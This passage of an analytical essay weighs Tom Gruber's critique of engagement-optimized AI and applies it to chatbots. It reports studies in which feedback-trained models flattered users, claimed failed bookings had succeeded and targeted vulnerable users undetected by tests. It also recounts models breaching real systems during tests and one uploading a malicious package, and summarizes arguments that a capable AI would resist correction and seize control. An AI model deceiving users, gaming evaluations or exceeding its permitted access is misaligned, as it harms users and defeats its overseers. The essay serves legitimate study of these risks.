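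Someone must also decide what counts as a benefit. Gruber says the company should decide, with its leaders "own[ing] it from the top", and points out that some harms are a matter of fact, such as a video full of known falsehoods. Fact-checking can identify a fake cure, but it can't determine whether an hour of political argument is good for a person.

The company could ask its users what they want, but in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) objects to making AI's goal satisfying preferences, because there is more to a flourishing life. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter users illustrates the problem, since a feed sorted by users' stated preferences showed them less from the other side. The best reply comes from Ben Vigoda, an AI entrepreneur interviewed alongside Gruber, who suggests letting people ask a feed what it has inferred about them and correct it. The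 company would then not have to define a good life for everyone, although a user who wanted only conspiracy videos could still get them.

### Regulation

Gruber ended his TechfestNW talk by asking viewers which hidden costs they should demand that companies count in their objective functions. When a Cisco executive asked him in Amsterdam about the European Union's AI Act, he said he was "bullish on the European regulation", but the reason he gave concerned language models rather than feeds. He feared that models released without protections would put biological weapons and cyberattacks within reach of many more amateurs. He had done some work with World Economic Forum groups that advised on the law, and he was impressed that legislators had listened. He also wanted action from the United States and, eventually, a worldwide agreement.

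The AI Act touches on his older concern by banning AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user. Neither law requires a company to include its users' benefit in the score its AI optimizes.

Gruber also proposed limiting open release, in which a developer lets anyone download and run a model. He said nobody could take back the models already in circulation, but governments might decide not to let companies give away "the one that's ten times bigger". Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, had up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ten months after Gruber spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with 671 billion.

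## Chatbots, and how his view compares with other accounts of AI risk

Gruber wanted to limit open models because of worries he had not raised in Seoul. He spoke there about software that chooses among posts and videos other people have made. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, writes its own replies and can fit each one to the person reading it.

### His warnings about chatbots

In 2023 Gruber told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that companies releasing chatbots to the public were running a trial on people without their consent. He also feared machines that could pass as human.

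In Amsterdam in February 2024, Gruber gave the example of a fraud from the week before, in which criminals used a fake video of a chief financial officer to authorize a $25 million payment. He expected more attacks, because anyone could now ask a model in plain language to write malicious code. But he thought defenders could stay ahead, since they were professionals and the attackers "mostly amateurs". He was too optimistic, given that in November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations.

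He offered no evidence that chatbots would help amateurs make biological weapons, but developers have since taken the possibility seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

Elections worried him most that year, when countries with about half the world's population were due to vote. He spoke of the good future ahead "if we survive 2024". Meta later said that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The figure covers only what fact-checkers examined on Meta's platforms, but it is not evidence that such material was widespread. The underlying fear that AI could sway voters still has some support. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 election,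 Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

Gruber also warned that chatbots were unreliable. When he asked ChatGPT what made GPT-4 better than earlier models, its list included making music, which GPT-4 could not do. It withdrew the claim when he asked for evidence. He called such a model a "language savant" with no strategy for thinking, and compared giving it control of machinery to putting a chimp in a cockpit. His advice to supervise these models has held up better than his description of their thinking, because developers have since trained models to work through problems step by step before answering.

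His most recent concern is people's attachment to AI. He told Loflin and Agrawal that AI's new role as a social partner could bring mental health support to many more people. But he wanted clear boundaries, and said an AI should not call itself "I" or "me", as Siri has done since its launch.

In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot calling itself "I" by showing 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated chatbot. Answers that used "I" instead of "the system" seemed more accurate and less risky, but only on one of the topics. Adding a spoken voice had a broader effect, making the chatbot seem more human overall and its information more accurate. If this holds for real chatbots, the spoken voice that Gruber helped make popular matters more than the "I" he wants to remove.

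Apple now presents restraint as a selling point. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the company had not designed the new Siri to flatter people and that Siri would resist attempts at romance (Moon, 2026, *Apple says Siri AI won't suck up to you*).

### Training a chatbot to please

In Amsterdam, Gruber did not apply his diagnosis of feeds to chatbots. He said that managers of older machine learning systems are responsible for the objective, but that with language models responsibility lies more in how a company applies them. This overlooks the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when developers train it further to produce replies that score well. The scores often depend on human ratings. If users supply those ratings, their approval becomes a proxy for helpfulness, much as engagement did for feeds.

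OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT and users complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed their delusions. The company withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

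Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown how far such training could go. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. The model answered, the simulated users approved or disapproved, and the researchers retrained it on those reactions over several rounds. They ran this in four settings:

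- Users in a therapy-like chat described a temptation, such as drug use, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- Users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed out of their sight.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views. When the team then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize and encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice.

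Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets two. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100 by giving each user the kind of response they approve of.

The remedies worked poorly. Safety examples did little even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began talking customers out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

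When Williams and colleagues had the retrained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result is relevant to Gruber's Big Mother, the AI that would nudge people for their own good, because it shows that an AI's stated concern for its owner is poor evidence that the AI helps them.

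The obvious weakness is that no real people took part, and the researchers deliberately built users who rewarded bad advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied real people in 2025. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Then, in two experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared reactions to flattering and more critical replies. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again.

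Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after short conversations, not what they later did. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea of fixing chatbots by asking users what they value. Users in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues could say that the algorithm's political tweets were less worth seeing, but people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may not notice that anything is wrong.

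### Time spent and advertising

Some companies train chatbots on engagement directly. In 2023 researchers at Chai, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, scored replies by how likely they were to keep users chatting. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users, choosing high-scoring replies lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Gruber criticized the same objective in feeds.

In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In about four in ten of the farewells they examined, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by using guilt or hinting that it had more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is a clearer gap between engagement and benefit than most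 of the feed experiments found, though the research covered companion apps, not general assistants.

OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, in February 2026. Less than 200 days later, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. OpenAI counts 89 countries with ads, while The Information counts 83.

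*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then auctions the ad space. A feed has to infer a person's wishes from clicks and scrolling, whereas ChatGPT's users often state them outright. Someone comparing accounting software may welcome an ad for it, as readers of classified ads do. But the same system could also learn that a person is lonely or in debt.

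When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimize for time spent. These promises are close to what Gruber asks of companies, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether it keeps them, and the temptation to break them will grow. In August, ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, while Meta took in nearly $50 for each daily user of its apps in 2024.

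Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to personalize ads and posts in December 2025. In January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, though Google already showed them beside AI answers in its search engine. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of ads, partly because ads would give the company a reason to prolong conversations. Subscriptions don't remove that reason entirely, since people who use a chatbot more are less likely to cancel.

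### Harris, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It brought together worries about propaganda, lost jobs and losing "control of our civilization". Tristan Harris signed it, as OODA Loop's *In an Open Letter, Tristan Harris et al. Call for a Pause* (2023) notes. So did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He later set out his case in a book with Nate Soares, the institute's president.

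| | Cause of harm | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber | The score leaves out users' benefit | AI learns to exploit human weaknesses that raise the score | Put human benefit into the score |
| Harris | Companies compete for attention | Each adopts manipulative features for fear of losing users to the others | Change the incentives through law, liability and shared standards |
| Russell | Engineers give machines fixed objectives | A recommender changes people so that their clicks are easier to predict | Build machines that are uncertain what people want and keep learning it |
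| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training produces AI with goals nobody chose | An AI more capable than people takes control and pursues those goals | Ban the development of superhuman AI worldwide |

Harris's view is the closest to Gruber's. In Seoul, Gruber quoted his line that "while we've been upgrading our machines, we've been downgrading humans." But Harris starts from market competition, which he calls a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". If one video site gives up three minutes of viewing to show an accurate explainer, a rival can take those minutes. In a 2023 talk, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin predicted that AI companies would compete for intimacy in the same way. On this view, a well-meaning company can do little on its own, whereas Gruber hopes that good leaders can simply choose a better objective.

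Facebook's history partly supports each of them. The company stopped counting angry reactions without losing activity, so competition does not block every improvement. But Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss in his new metric, as Harris would expect.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing what its users like than by just learning it. The feed Gruber describes, by contrast, finds weaknesses that people already have. Suppose a reader with mixed views clicks on half the political posts she sees, while a committed partisan clicks on eight in ten from his own side. A system that plans ahead gains by turning the first reader into someone like the second, even if it loses a few clicks along the way.

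This requires a system that optimizes for later clicks as well as the next one. YouTube engineers described such a recommender in 2019, but it is hard to know how far ahead any commercial feed optimizes in practice. Williams and colleagues cite two studies in which recommenders learned to shift their users' preferences, but both used simulated users. When they trained their own chatbot over as many as ten steps of conversation, it did not become significantly more harmful, perhaps because the training was unstable. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that a feed can change opinions, but did not test whether people became more predictable.

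Russell's remedy is also more radical than Gruber's. If a company adds a benefit term to its score, the machine still pursues a fixed target and will exploit whatever the term leaves out. Russell wants the machine to treat people's choices as evidence about what they want, and to remain uncertain about what that is. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so would suggest it was doing something wrong. But choices are weak evidence in the cases that trouble Gruber, where someone watches for three hours and regrets it.

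Yudkowsky and Soares make the most extreme claim, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree with Gruber that a machine can pursue the wrong goal without malice. But they think a better score would not solve the problem, because training does not reliably give a system the goal the score measures. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI with similarly unintended goals would resist correction and use the world's resources for its own ends, killing everyone.

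The philosopher Will MacAskill replies that evolution is a poor guide, because developers can test a model in many situations, correct it and examine its internal workings. This is reassuring only to the extent that the tests detect the problem, and in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, standard tests mostly did not.

Unlike Russell or Yudkowsky and Soares, Gruber deals with systems that exist now and have human owners. The objective he criticizes can be fixed because Meta's staff can rewrite a ranking formula and the old feed cannot stop them. A person can also leave the contest he describes by closing the app, which nobody could do if a superhuman AI controlled the power supply.

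### Whether AGI was a distraction

In 2019, Gruber called AGI "a distraction today" because AI was already exploiting people's weaknesses and would go on doing so "long before we get anywhere close" to general intelligence. His expectation that AGI was far off was mainstream. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061.

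By 2024 Gruber took the prospect more seriously. In Amsterdam, he said that if AGI arrived, people would live alongside a superintelligence able to do everything they could "better and faster", and that it would "change everything". Yet he predicted "a great time with augmentation" as long as boards of directors were human, without explaining how the directors would stay in charge of something that outperformed them. In Auckland that November, he looked ahead to AGI again but mostly discussed work. In May 2025, he did not mention losing control of AI when he told Loyola's graduates about three causes for anxiety: not knowing what to believe, AI doing the work of new graduates, and failing democracies.

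Forecast timelines have become much shorter since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" by then, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). These forecasts may be wrong, but AGI is no longer remote enough to dismiss, so Gruber's claim about "today", made in 2019, no longer applies.

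Events in 2026 also weakened the division between present harms and loss of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta's and Google's models also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

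These cases resemble Gruber's chimp in the cockpit more than a machine rebelling against its makers, because human error made them possible and the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But the models also crossed boundaries that their developers believed were in place, which is a modest version of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Better supervision would address both concerns.

Gruber was justified in saying in 2019 that AI that manipulates people was already doing harm, but that didn't mean people could leave the risk from superhuman AI until later. Whether they could depends on how bad the harm would be, how long preparation takes and whether anyone could repair the damage. Facebook could still correct its treatment of angry reactions more than two years after the 2018 change, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would get a second attempt with a superhuman AI.

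"Distraction" also implies that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The two causes may still compete for research money and legislators' time, which are more limited than people's concern.
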